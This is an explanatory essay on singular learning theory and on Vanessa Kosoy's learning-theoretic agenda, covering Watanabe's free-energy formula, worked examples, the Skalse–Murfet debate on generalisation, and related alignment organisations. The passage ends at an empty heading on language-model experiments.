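# Vanessa Kosoy on singular learning theory and its place beside the learning-theoretic agenda

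## Background: two mathematical theories of learning

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics. It describes how a Bayesian learner behaves when many settings of a model's parameters give exactly the same predictions, as is normal for neural networks. The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents of any kind. Researchers pursue both in the hope of making advanced AI systems safe. Both also relate to the old puzzle of why neural networks usually do well on examples outside the training set, even though they often have enough adjustable weights to memorise the training examples.

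### The learning-theoretic agenda

The learning-theoretic agenda is the work of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. On a forum profile, Kosoy lists three current positions: research lead at CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), director of AI research at the Israeli non-profit ALTER, and PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. Kosoy describes the doctoral research and the research for CORAL and ALTER as the same work. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for funding to hire a third researcher, Kosoy wrote that Alex Appel was the only other member of the team and that spending over the past year was about $400,000.

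Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018 and updated the description in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). There, Kosoy argues for a mathematical theory because experiments alone give little reason for confidence about larger systems, new architectures or unfamiliar domains. With a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned (that it pursues the goals its makers intended) under stated assumptions, and the debate would then be about whether those assumptions hold. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password.

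The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more initial weight to those that a shorter program can express. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. No computer can run it, because no algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy treats it as a toy model, and much of the agenda is finding out what it lacks.

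First, it has no limit on computation. Capping the running time of the programs in the prior typically makes the agent computable, but still far too slow. Mathematicians do know some priors for which a learner can approach the best possible performance in polynomial time, such as priors over worlds with a small number of states and fixed odds of moving between them. But these priors are too limited to describe the real world, usually don't include Occam's razor, and require that the agent can undo every move. A prior that favours simplicity, is rich enough for the real world and is still quick to learn is missing. Kosoy calls it the "frugal universal prior".

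Kosoy also wants frequentist guarantees. By definition, AIXI does as well as possible on average over its prior. A frequentist guarantee is stronger because it proves that the learner approaches the best performance for every data source in some class. Kosoy argues that we observe only one universe, and a good average over an imaginary ensemble of universes is no reason to expect success in this one. Humans are a hint that such guarantees exist, since evolution selected them for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. A guarantee would also show how much data a learner needs, which matters if the plan is for an AI to learn human values within a practical time.

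There are two obstacles. The first is traps, or irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one world button A leads permanently to a good state and button B to a bad one, and that in another world the buttons are swapped. No agent can guarantee that it will do well in both, because it would have to press a button to find out which world it was in. The second obstacle is nonrealizability, meaning that the true environment is usually too complicated to be among the hypotheses the agent can feasibly consider, most obviously when the environment contains other agents like itself.

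Infra-Bayesianism is the part of the agenda that deals with this second obstacle, though people often mistake it for the whole. Kosoy explains in a summary of later work with Appel that an infra-Bayesian model uses a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution, so a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The remaining gaps on Kosoy's list are further from the theory of neural networks. AIXI's utility depends only on its own observations, but people care about things they never see, such as how many others have malaria. AIXI also measures a hypothesis's simplicity by how easily it describes the agent's own inputs, whereas a physicist looks for simple equations about particles and fields. Finally, AIXI provides no way to tell which systems in the world are agents.

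### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician in Tokyo, built singular learning theory with students and collaborators over more than twenty years. It describes a learner that receives n independent samples from an unknown true distribution and has to predict the next one. It contains no agents, actions or rewards. Kosoy did not help develop the theory and has written about it only in short remarks.

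The learner's model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the weights w, a list of d numbers. Before seeing any data, the learner assigns a probability to every region of possible weights, and this assignment is called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that setting gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they total one, which gives the posterior. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior, instead of picking the best setting.

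The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. Textbook statistics assumes that this map is one-to-one and that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. A hidden unit of the common ReLU type passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network computing the same function. This freedom exists at every setting of the weights, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. But a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights without affecting the function, and that freedom exists only at some settings. Jesse Hoogland's introductory essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* treats local freedoms of this kind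 as the most important to the theory. A network can gain or lose them during training, which changes the number of weights that affect its output.

As a result, the textbook penalty for complexity is wrong. Bayesian statisticians compare models by their free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. Lower is better. In the textbook case, the free energy is roughly the loss on the data plus a penalty of (d/2) log n. This penalty comes from the share of the prior that the data leave plausible. If K(w) is the amount by which the average loss at weights w exceeds the lowest achievable average loss, then n samples largely rule out the settings where n·K(w) is well above 1. When K is bowl-shaped, a sum of d squares, the remaining settings lie within about 1/√n of the best one in each of the d directions. Their share of the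 prior is then about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n.

Each parameter therefore adds a penalty of half a log n, as Levine (2026) reminds mathematicians new to the subject in *Math for AI safety*. With n = 10,000, the penalty is about 4.6 per parameter, or 4.6 million for a network with a million weights, even if few of them affect its predictions. That cannot be right when K is flat in some directions, because no amount of data narrows the posterior along a direction that does not change the predictions.

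The repair is sometimes easy. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to bring the theory into AI safety, gave a simple example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a model has ten weights, but near its minimum the loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other two weights do not affect the loss there, so one counts eight parameters instead of ten. This repair fails where sets of equally good weights cross one another or come to a point, because the posterior there does not look like a bell curve and counting directions does not give the volume.

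Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the solution, which is to measure the volume itself. As ε goes to zero, the share of the prior on weights with K(w) < ε shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm turns this volume into a penalty, and Watanabe's theorem makes the step rigorous:

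Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The symbols have these meanings:

- Fₙ is the free energy after n samples.
- w₀ is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible average loss on the true distribution.
- Lₙ(w₀) is the loss per sample of that setting on the n samples, where the loss on a sample is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it.
- λ is the learning coefficient, a positive number.
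- m is the multiplicity of λ, a whole number between 1 and d.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The formula leaves out a random term that does not grow with n. For a textbook model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the old penalty. For a singular model whose prior is positive at the singular points, λ is smaller than d/2.

### An example with two weights

Compare two models with two weights each, a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, and n = 10,000 samples.

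The first is a linear regression with two independent inputs whose true coefficients are both zero. With suitable scaling, K = w₁² + w₂², which is smallest only when both weights are zero. Here λ = 2/2 = 1 and m = 1, and the penalty is log 10,000, or about 9.2.

The second is a minimal neural network with one input x, one hidden unit without a nonlinearity, and output w₁w₂x. The true output is again zero apart from noise. Here K = w₁²w₂², which vanishes whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross with a singular point where the arms meet. Watanabe finds λ by using coordinates in which K is a product of even powers. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist, and in this case K already has the right form. Each factor with exponent 2 contributes 1/2, λ is the smallest of these contributions, and m is the number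 of factors that attain it. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the penalty is 9.2/2 − log 9.2 ≈ 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4.

In the regression, the weights with K below 1/n fill a disc of radius 0.01, about 0.008 per cent of the square. In the small network, they fill a thickened cross that covers 5.6 per cent of the square, about 700 times as much.

The learning coefficient depends on both the model and the truth. If the true slope were 1 and the prior were wide enough to include it, the best settings of the network would lie on the smooth curve w₁w₂ = 1. Then m would drop to 1 and the penalty would rise to 4.6, the same as for an ordinary regression with a single slope. So the redundant weight adds nothing to the penalty when the true slope is 1, and when the true slope is zero it makes the network's penalty lower than that of the regression, which has one weight fewer.

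### From free energy to prediction

Prediction error also depends on λ. The expected loss on the next sample equals the expected free energy after n + 1 samples minus the expected free energy after n, and the term λ log n grows by about λ/n at each step. The Bayesian learner's expected generalisation error is its average loss on new data beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. When the model can express the truth, this error is therefore about λ/n, which is 0.0001 for the regression above and 0.00005 for the little network.

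Watanabe's review assumes a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. The bound holds if the model can represent the true distribution or is regular in the textbook sense. If the model is singular and cannot represent the true distribution, as is presumably the case for any real language model, the bound can fail and the free energy can behave differently. The benefit of singularities also comes from Bayesian averaging. A learner that picks the single setting with the highest likelihood fits the training data better than the Bayesian learner but predicts new data worse. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which ends at one setting of the weights, so Levine treats λ/n as exact only for Bayesian learning.

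Another consequence matters for AI safety because it concerns which solution a learner ends up with. Different regions of weight space have their own losses and learning coefficients, and the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. Suppose a rough solution has λ = 4, and a more accurate one has λ = 5 and a loss that is lower by 0.001 per sample. With little data, the posterior favours the rough solution. Once 0.001·n exceeds log n, at around 9,100 samples, it moves to the accurate one. Watanabe calls this internal model selection. It also operates between solutions with equal loss, where the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) emphasises this case.

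### Who applies the theory to AI safety

For years, few people outside Watanabe's group worked on singular learning theory. Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on applying it to alignment. Hoogland came to the theory through a training programme for alignment researchers in the winter of 2022. They work through Timaeus, an organisation announced in October 2023. Its first subjects were singular learning theory and "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network during training.

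By early 2025 Timaeus was describing its agenda as understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour. It planned to use singular learning theory to link four kinds of structure, including statistical patterns in the data and the shape of the loss landscape, and to develop techniques that would affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models. In a talk that September, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) likened the field to steam engineering before there was a science of steam engines. In a hiring notice for January 2026, Timaeus gave its mission as "breakthrough scientific progress on alignment", with research on applying singular learning theory to the field's foundational problems.

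Timaeus has since become part of a larger non-profit, Resolution, whose founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland and their Timaeus colleague Stan van Wingerden. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter of 15 June, that Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute were forming the non-profit, then called Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is base funding and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

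Resolution's stated aim is to make people more confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be aligned. Its founders expect singular learning theory to help show when and where to intervene in training, but they look to other research, such as work on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, to decide what behaviour to aim for. They note that guarantees of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They do not plan to prove such guarantees for neural networks, and hope instead to prove guarantees for alignment methods, assuming that training behaves in certain ways.

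## What Kosoy has said about singular learning theory

Kosoy has written little about singular learning theory. The known remarks date from 2023 and 2024, and only the last, a forum review of about 500 words, discusses the theory in any detail. All are favourable, although in 2023 Kosoy gave two reasons for working on other things.

### A low priority in 2023

Kosoy's earliest remark on singular learning theory is a brief parenthetical in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which Kosoy published on 19 April 2023. It appears in a discussion of ways to find the frugal universal prior, the efficient form of Occam's razor that the agenda still lacks. One way is to design the prior from scratch. Another is to infer it from a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise, since they may already be learning with such a prior. Kosoy noted that mainstream academics were already working on such theories,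 and called singular learning theory "another interesting approach".

In an undated forum comment, Kosoy gives an example of how such a theory would be useful. If we knew that a network followed a reasonable formal version of Occam's razor, and we had trained it on a million days on which the sun set, we could predict that it would not confidently expect the sun to stay up on some future day. We have no such guarantee yet, because nobody knows for which prior deep learning generalises well. Kosoy sees this as a gap in our mathematics rather than a fact about the networks.

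Kosoy's first reason for giving deep learning theory a low priority was that academics already paid it a lot of attention. This applies better to the field as a whole than to singular learning theory, which very few people were working on in early 2023. The second reason was that a substantial breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable, though Kosoy conceded that some other parts of the learning-theoretic agenda might carry the same risk. Kosoy still thought alignment researchers could reasonably work on deep learning theory if they were especially well placed to do so and had the discipline to keep results to themselves where necessary.

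### Would the theory make AI more capable?

Kosoy did not describe how a breakthrough would have this effect, but Murfet did in a comment under *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, where a reader had asked whether predicting scaling laws would help capabilities more than alignment. Scaling laws are regular curves that show how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and computation grow. Murfet wrote that nobody understood why transformers, the networks behind current language models, follow them. With a theory, engineers might make the curves steeper or give small models abilities that otherwise need large ones.

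A small change in steepness would greatly change how much computation a given improvement takes. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Halving that part then takes about a million times as much computation. If the exponent were −0.1, it would take about a thousand times as much.

Murfet still favoured going ahead, because it is hard to align what you do not understand. Some features of intelligence may arise for fundamental reasons in any sufficiently capable system. If the features that matter for alignment are among them, researchers can study them now and expect them to persist in larger systems. Murfet compared this hope with research on ideal agents, which is close to Kosoy's own field. If those features are not universal, we have to get lucky, and stay lucky as systems grow. Murfet concluded that we seem to know enough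 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but not enough to align it, so we have to take some risks. Hoogland, replying to the same reader, called the effect on capabilities the biggest uncertainty about the approach, but thought the benefits of understanding networks far outweighed those of improving them.

Much of this depends on whether engineers can reach AGI without a theory. Murfet accepted that if trial and error will stall before then, theoretical research is probably bad on balance, since it might supply the missing step. Kosoy had more reason than Murfet to worry about that. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that existing systems still lacked very important ingredients of a dangerous AI and estimated that such an AI was multiple decades away. Kosoy also declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful, because that information was better kept private.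 Given those beliefs, Murfet's reasoning supports caution about what to publish. Neither of them tried to estimate how large the benefit or the harm would be.

### The interview with Petillo

The interview, meant for beginners, took place between November 2023 and May 2024. Petillo asked whether theorists and experimenters in AI safety were working together. Kosoy answered that they hardly were, but made an exception for the people working on singular learning theory, who were "much more interfaced with experimental work, which is good". Kosoy's own research and that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was then supporting Kosoy, had much less contact with experiments. Kosoy hoped to set up an experimental group to work closely with the theory but had not got around to it.

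This was real credit, because Kosoy wants both experiments, which should give theorists new phenomena to explain, and theory, which should tell experimenters which questions are worth testing. But Kosoy thinks theory is scarcer. One reason is a common worry in the agenda about extrapolating from experiments, which is that without a theory, nobody would see that a trend was about to break. Algorithms are also mathematical objects, so a mathematician can study them without waiting for data, whereas a physicist often has to wait.

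Earlier in the interview, Petillo had asked whether the learning-theoretic agenda could ever help to judge the safety of large language models. Kosoy described three paths to impact:

- Someone develops a theory of deep learning, or at least some well-supported conjectures, and researchers combine it with Kosoy's theory of agents. They could then prove things about systems built with deep learning, or argue for them strongly.
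- Researchers use the theory of agents to invent new learning algorithms that are not deep learning and that they understand from the start.
- Researchers prove that some simplified algorithm is aligned, and engineers build a practical system by analogy with it.

Kosoy's example of such an analogy was deep Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, a program keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and under suitable conditions these estimates provably converge to the right values. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and it often works even though the proof no longer applies.

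Singular learning theory would be most useful on the first path. Kosoy did not mention it there, but said elsewhere in the interview that people would hopefully solve the mystery of deep learning one day, and that the solution could then be integrated into the theory of agents. Kosoy was leaving that job to others and working at a more general level, where even a complete theory of neural networks would leave much undone. Kosoy gave three reasons for this choice. The algorithms that lead to AGI may not be today's. What it means for a system to be aligned is a broader question than any particular algorithm. And the theory should cover humans, because an AI may have to learn its values from them.

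Kosoy made one other remark that comes close to singular learning theory. Petillo had been talking about what a network can "understand", and Kosoy answered that what a network can learn depends not just on the functions it can express but on the whole loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss at every setting of the weights. Watanabe's theory is also about the shape of this surface. But Kosoy was asking whether gradient descent will reach a good solution, and Watanabe's theory does not cover this because it describes an ideal Bayesian learner.

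### The review of developmental interpretability

Kosoy took up that problem at the end of 2024, when the forum LessWrong invited its users to review posts from the previous year and Kosoy reviewed the founding post of developmental interpretability. That post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), proposed organising the field around phase transitions. In singular learning theory, a phase transition is a sudden move of the posterior from one region of weight space to another, such as from the rough solution to the accurate one at around 9,100 samples in the earlier example. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes researchers see during training are phase transitions. If so, researchers might be able to detect a dangerous ability as it forms, find the weights involved, and intervene or stop the training.

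Kosoy called this one of the most interesting research agendas in alignment. In Kosoy's view, it was one of the few that tried to understand deep learning directly with a powerful mathematical tool that seemed suitable, and it kept a strong balance between theory and experiment. Kosoy thought it might therefore come to connect theoretical and empirical research, and might work well with the learning-theoretic agenda.

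Kosoy's first reservation was that generalisation should be at the centre, rather than phase transitions. Kosoy agreed that transitions might be crucial, but thought singular learning theory could potentially explain generalisation whether or not they occur. Generalisation matters in practice because a method for aligning an AI has to keep working in situations outside the AI's training data, and we need to know what conditions would guarantee that, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. It also matters to Kosoy's interest in human values. People's behaviour comes from their values through a learning process in the brain. If that process generalises as artificial learners do, a theory of generalisation could help an AI infer the values from the behaviour, or at least help theorists define "human values" precisely enough to analyse.

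The alignment researcher John Wentworth had already argued for watching for phase transitions in the comments under the post. Between transitions, a system changes slowly enough that people watching it can see where it is heading and react, but at a transition extrapolation fails. This argument is much like Kosoy's own warning about trends that suddenly break, and it is a good reason to watch for transitions. But it does not establish whether a network that has changed slowly will behave well on unfamiliar inputs. Hoogland and colleagues also said their plan could fail if networks acquire most of their important structure gradually. A theory of generalisation would still be useful in that case.

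### Two missing pieces

Kosoy's other reservation was that singular learning theory lacks two key pieces. One is a link between ideal Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which engineers use to train networks. SGD makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to reduce the loss on a random batch of examples. Exact Bayesian inference over the weights of a large network would take far too much computation.

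Kosoy suggested replacing the ideal learner with a practical one, perhaps SGD or a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. A Markov chain Monte Carlo method takes a random walk through the weights that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The relaxation time is how long the walk takes to become independent of its starting point. Kosoy wondered whether some geometric quantity determines the relaxation time, just as the learning coefficient λ determines how much data a learner needs.

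A simple case shows why λ cannot describe both the ideal posterior and the time needed to reach it. Suppose a ridge separates two valleys in the loss landscape, the top of the ridge is 0.01 per sample above the valley floors, and n = 10,000. The ideal posterior weighs the two valleys by their free energies, however high the ridge is. A random walk that takes small steps has to climb over the ridge, and the typical number of steps grows roughly like e^(0.01·n), which here is e^100, or about 10^43. Lowering the ridge would shorten this delay without changing either valley's learning coefficient, so the delay can't be inferred from the coefficients. Kosoy similarly objected that AIXI, as an ideal learner, ignores how much computation it would need.

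People who apply the theory agree about this gap. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland had already called the connection between Bayesian inference and SGD the biggest source of doubt, but still thought it unlikely that singularities would be irrelevant to SGD. Hoogland and colleagues gave as a reason that the same loss landscape shapes both the path of SGD and the posterior. That makes some relationship likely, but it does not show how close the relationship is.

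The other missing piece is an explanation of what is special about neural networks. Many models are singular, and most of them would be useless for recognising images or writing text. For example, a device could replace every input with another one, according to a fixed but arbitrary list, before the network receives it. If all inputs are equally likely, the network and device together are exactly as singular as the original network, with the same range of learning coefficients. But the functions that are simple for the combined model are scrambled versions of those that are simple for the original network, so the combined model would generalise badly on ordinary data.

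Kosoy offered two guesses about what the explanation might look like. One is that some universality property makes transformers, or something similar, about as good as any architecture can be. The other is that λ, for particular architectures, is related to another measure of simplicity that we have independent reasons to trust. The length of the shortest program, which AIXI uses, is one such measure. A commenter on *My criticism of singular learning theory* similarly said that an answer needs some ingredient specific to neural networks. The commenter knew of only a few such results, on tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks, and considered them far from enough.

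Kosoy wrote that if both pieces were in place, singular learning theory would be the theory for understanding deep learning, and maybe learning in general. This is much more favorable than the 2023 remark, but the condition is demanding because the two pieces make up a large part of the original puzzle. Kosoy's list also leaves out nonrealizability, which the learning-theoretic agenda treats as a main obstacle and Hoogland had listed as a serious objection to the theory.

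Kosoy did not mention capabilities in the review, so it is unclear whether Kosoy still had the worry from 2023. If so, it would apply especially to the two missing pieces. Knowing how long training takes to find a good solution, and why some architectures generalise better than others, could help people build stronger systems as well as safer ones.

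## What the theorems and experiments show about generalisation

In 2023, a year before Kosoy asked in her review what is special about neural networks, Joar Skalse and Daniel Murfet argued about the same point on the same forum. Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier studied how networks generalise, began the argument with *My criticism of singular learning theory*, denying that the theory explains generalisation. Murfet conceded a good deal in reply and divided the problem in a way that makes the evidence easier to judge.

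### Two questions

Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to settling the general question of how a model with more parameters than data can predict new data well. Murfet thought it was far from settling the specific question of why neural networks, out of all models of that size, do so on natural data such as photographs and text.

In one of Skalse's examples, a network with 500,000 weights learns to recognise digits from 50,000 handwritten examples. If every weight counted in full, the textbook estimate of its error on new data would be d/2n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of examples. That gives 5, which is worse than assigning all ten digits equal probability, which has an error of at most log 10, or 2.3. Watanabe's theorem replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ. A singular model of this size can have a λ of 5,000, which would reduce the estimate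 to 0.1. This would remove the contradiction, but the theorem doesn't show that λ is that low for a network learning digits. The calculation is also rough, because the formula is for large n and this network has ten weights for every example.

Skalse noted that a network that generalises well can usually also fit randomly assigned labels. It could therefore have fitted the real labels in many ways that would not generalise, so a limit on the functions it can express does not explain its success. Other oversized models can also work. A commenter pointed out that polynomial regression often improves as one adds terms far beyond the number of data points.

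Murfet attached three conditions to the claim about the general question. The limit of unlimited data has to be a fair approximation, the error of an ideal Bayesian learner has to resemble that of a trained network, and the bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio has to hold. For the specific question, Murfet offered only a reduction. Suppose a learner draws one setting of the weights from the posterior and predicts with that. Its expected loss on new data is roughly

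L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here L₀ is roughly the loss of the best parameter setting, and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit to the data varies across the posterior. The specific question is then why L₀, λ and ν are small for neural networks on natural data, and Murfet did not know the answer.

Skalse accepted the reduction and said that Murfet had described the criticism perfectly. Skalse had never found the general question very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian gives some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, regardless of how many parameters that takes. Murfet had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed the theory had answered the specific question, and agreed that introductory essays had encouraged this belief. The two mostly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how valuable the reduction is.

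### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse's argument was that a learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over the weights and from its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. The theory guarantees good predictions relative to the learner's own built-in preferences. Whether those preferences suit the real world is a separate matter. To show that they might not, Skalse proposed a model with 15 weights:

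f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is (1, 1), which the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because when the other four products are zero, many weights can vary without changing the function. If so, the learner would select a complicated function over a simple one. Murfet considered an earlier version of the example, which compared x⁴ with the zero function, and was not sure which had the lower coefficient.

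The doubt was justified, because λ is the same for every polynomial the model can express. If the inputs vary enough to tell the polynomials apart, K behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient of the polynomial. No two of these errors share a weight, so their contributions to λ add up. The good settings for a coefficient form a smooth surface if its true value is not zero, and a cross like the one in the two-weight example if it is zero. The contribution is 1/2 in both cases, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. If the only input is x = 1, the data constrain only the sum of the coefficients, and λ is 1/2 for every polynomial.

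Skalse's polynomial therefore fails as an example about λ. The multiplicity m still gives some of the intended preference. It is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant 1, which favours x⁴ by 4 log log n, but this term grows much more slowly than λ log n. Even the multiplicities are equal for x⁴ and the zero function.

The general point is still correct, and a model with one weight, w, shows it. Suppose the model computes a constant at one setting of w and a complicated function at another. Near the first setting, the predictions change in proportion to the distance w moves, so if the constant is the true function, K grows like the square of that distance. Near the second, they change in proportion to the square of the distance, so if the complicated function is the true one, K grows like the fourth power. The weights with K below ε therefore lie within about ε^(1/2) of the first setting or ε^(1/4)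 of the second. With ε = 1/10,000, those distances are 0.01 and 0.1. This makes λ equal to 1/2 for the constant and 1/4 for the complicated function. Swapping the two functions would give the constant the smaller λ, and Watanabe's theorem holds in both cases.

Murfet agreed that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine weights that are already almost right, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Because the volume shrinks like ε^λ, halving the permitted error takes about λ more bits of information about the weights. The length of the shortest program for a function doesn't involve searching for better weights.

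Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. The learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, so a strange map will produce strange coefficients. Forré also thought λ/n was a very satisfying result about generalisation, though it applies to Bayesian learners and not to the networks most people want to understand.

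Forré is right that λ depends on the map by definition. But the specific question depends on the value of λ for the map of a transformer trained on text, which the definition alone does not give. Hoogland tried to address this by arguing that Skalse's polynomial was unrepresentative. In a ReLU network, simpler functions leave more of the weights free, and Hoogland expected the same of algorithms built from loops and conditions. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but it is an additional claim about them that does not follow from the general theorems.

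Another commenter sketches a case where a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can switch off its spare unit in several ways, each of which leaves some weights free, so λ is lower than it would be for data from a network with four active units. This gives the learner an advantage on data from smaller networks. An answer must also show that small networks describe the real world well, since the advantage helps in practice only if they do, and no theorem about loss landscapes can establish that.

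Skalse preferred a different explanation, based on a bias towards simple functions. Picking a network's weights at random produces a particular function with probability very roughly 2^(−C), where C is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so ten extra bits make a function about a thousand times less likely. Training behaves, to a first approximation, like picking at random among the weights that fit the data. A commenter replied that a bound of this kind holds for any simple map from parameters to functions, including those of polynomial models that generalise poorly. If so, Skalse's explanation does not yet distinguish neural networks from such models either.

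Mathematicians have slowly added to the few network-specific results that Murfet could list in 2023. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula did not apply. Upper bounds are the useful kind because they also limit λ/n, but these networks are far simpler than a transformer. Automation may speed up progress. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that AI agents at Resolution took about a week, and an estimated $135,000 of computation, to write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities. The team has reportedly already used the proof to extend parts of singular learning theory. The question of generalisation also remains open outside singular learning theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*,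 but write that no unified framework explains why or how neural networks perform so well.

### The limit of unlimited data

Skalse's other main complaint was that Watanabe's theorems describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, where good generalisation is no surprise. The puzzle is why networks generalise well with far less data. Classical learning theory already covers the infinite-data case for any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). With enough data, a classifier that fits its training set as well as the class allows will almost certainly come close to the lowest error possible in that class.

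This understates the value of λ/n, which gives the rate at which the error falls and depends on the true distribution, whereas the VC bound must hold in the worst case. But a rate that holds only for enormous n may not help much with a real network. Murfet thought that only experiments can show where the approximation works, and that the question was still open for large language models.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob took the objection further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's limit holds the number of weights fixed while the amount of data grows. In the worst case, the data needed for the limit to apply is exponential in the number of weights, and networks have a great many weights. Exact singularities are also fragile. If a network can only approximate the ideal solution, even very closely, its true loss will usually be shaped like an ordinary bowl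 near the minimum, apart from symmetries of the architecture.

Suppose we change the one-weight example slightly, so that K = w⁴ + 0.01w². Strictly, λ is 1/2, because the w² term dominates near zero. But with fewer than about 10,000 samples, the posterior is too wide for that term to matter much, and the model behaves as though λ were 1/4. So a singularity that is only approximate can still describe learning over a useful range of n, although the theorem gives no condition for when this happens.

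Vaintrob argued that this separation of scales often breaks down in realistic networks. One example was approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction. The singular approximation works if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are large compared with 1/√n. In trained networks they tend to shrink gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4 and the first value is 1, the hundredth is 0.16 and the thousandth is still 0.06, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob reported that the approximation then gives even the wrong power of n in the free energy, but left out most of the calculation.

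The other example was a network that learns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Experiments on it confirm the predictions of a different theory, which treats each neuron's weights as random draws from a common distribution. The leading term in that theory's free energy is not a rational number, whereas Watanabe's λ always is.

If Vaintrob is right, Murfet's answer to the general question is weaker than it looks, because its first condition fails for some realistic networks even when the learning is perfectly Bayesian. Vaintrob admired Timaeus's experiments but argued that they measure quantities any Bayesian learner has, so their success is not evidence that singularities explain the results.

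### Testing the free energy formula in a small network

Chen, Lau and colleagues ran the clearest test of the formula itself in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They studied a network trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network has only 18 weights, so they could calculate the learning coefficients of its main solutions exactly.

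Each solution arranges the features as the corners of a polygon. The pentagon stores five features and ignores one, with a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. The hexagon stores all six, with a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 3/2 higher because storing the sixth feature fixes three more weights, and each adds 1/2. The formula predicted that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. When the team sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets for each sample size n, it moved between n = 600 and n = 700.

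This is good evidence that the formula can work with modest amounts of data, which was one of Murfet's conditions. But with 18 weights and 600 samples, the model had fewer parameters than data, so the result hardly bears on the general question. It is also irrelevant to the specific question because the data were artificial. The result mainly shows how structure forms. Ordinary training also paused at polygon solutions, and its estimated λ rose as its loss fell, but the team never saw it jump from pentagon to hexagon.

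### Experiments on language models

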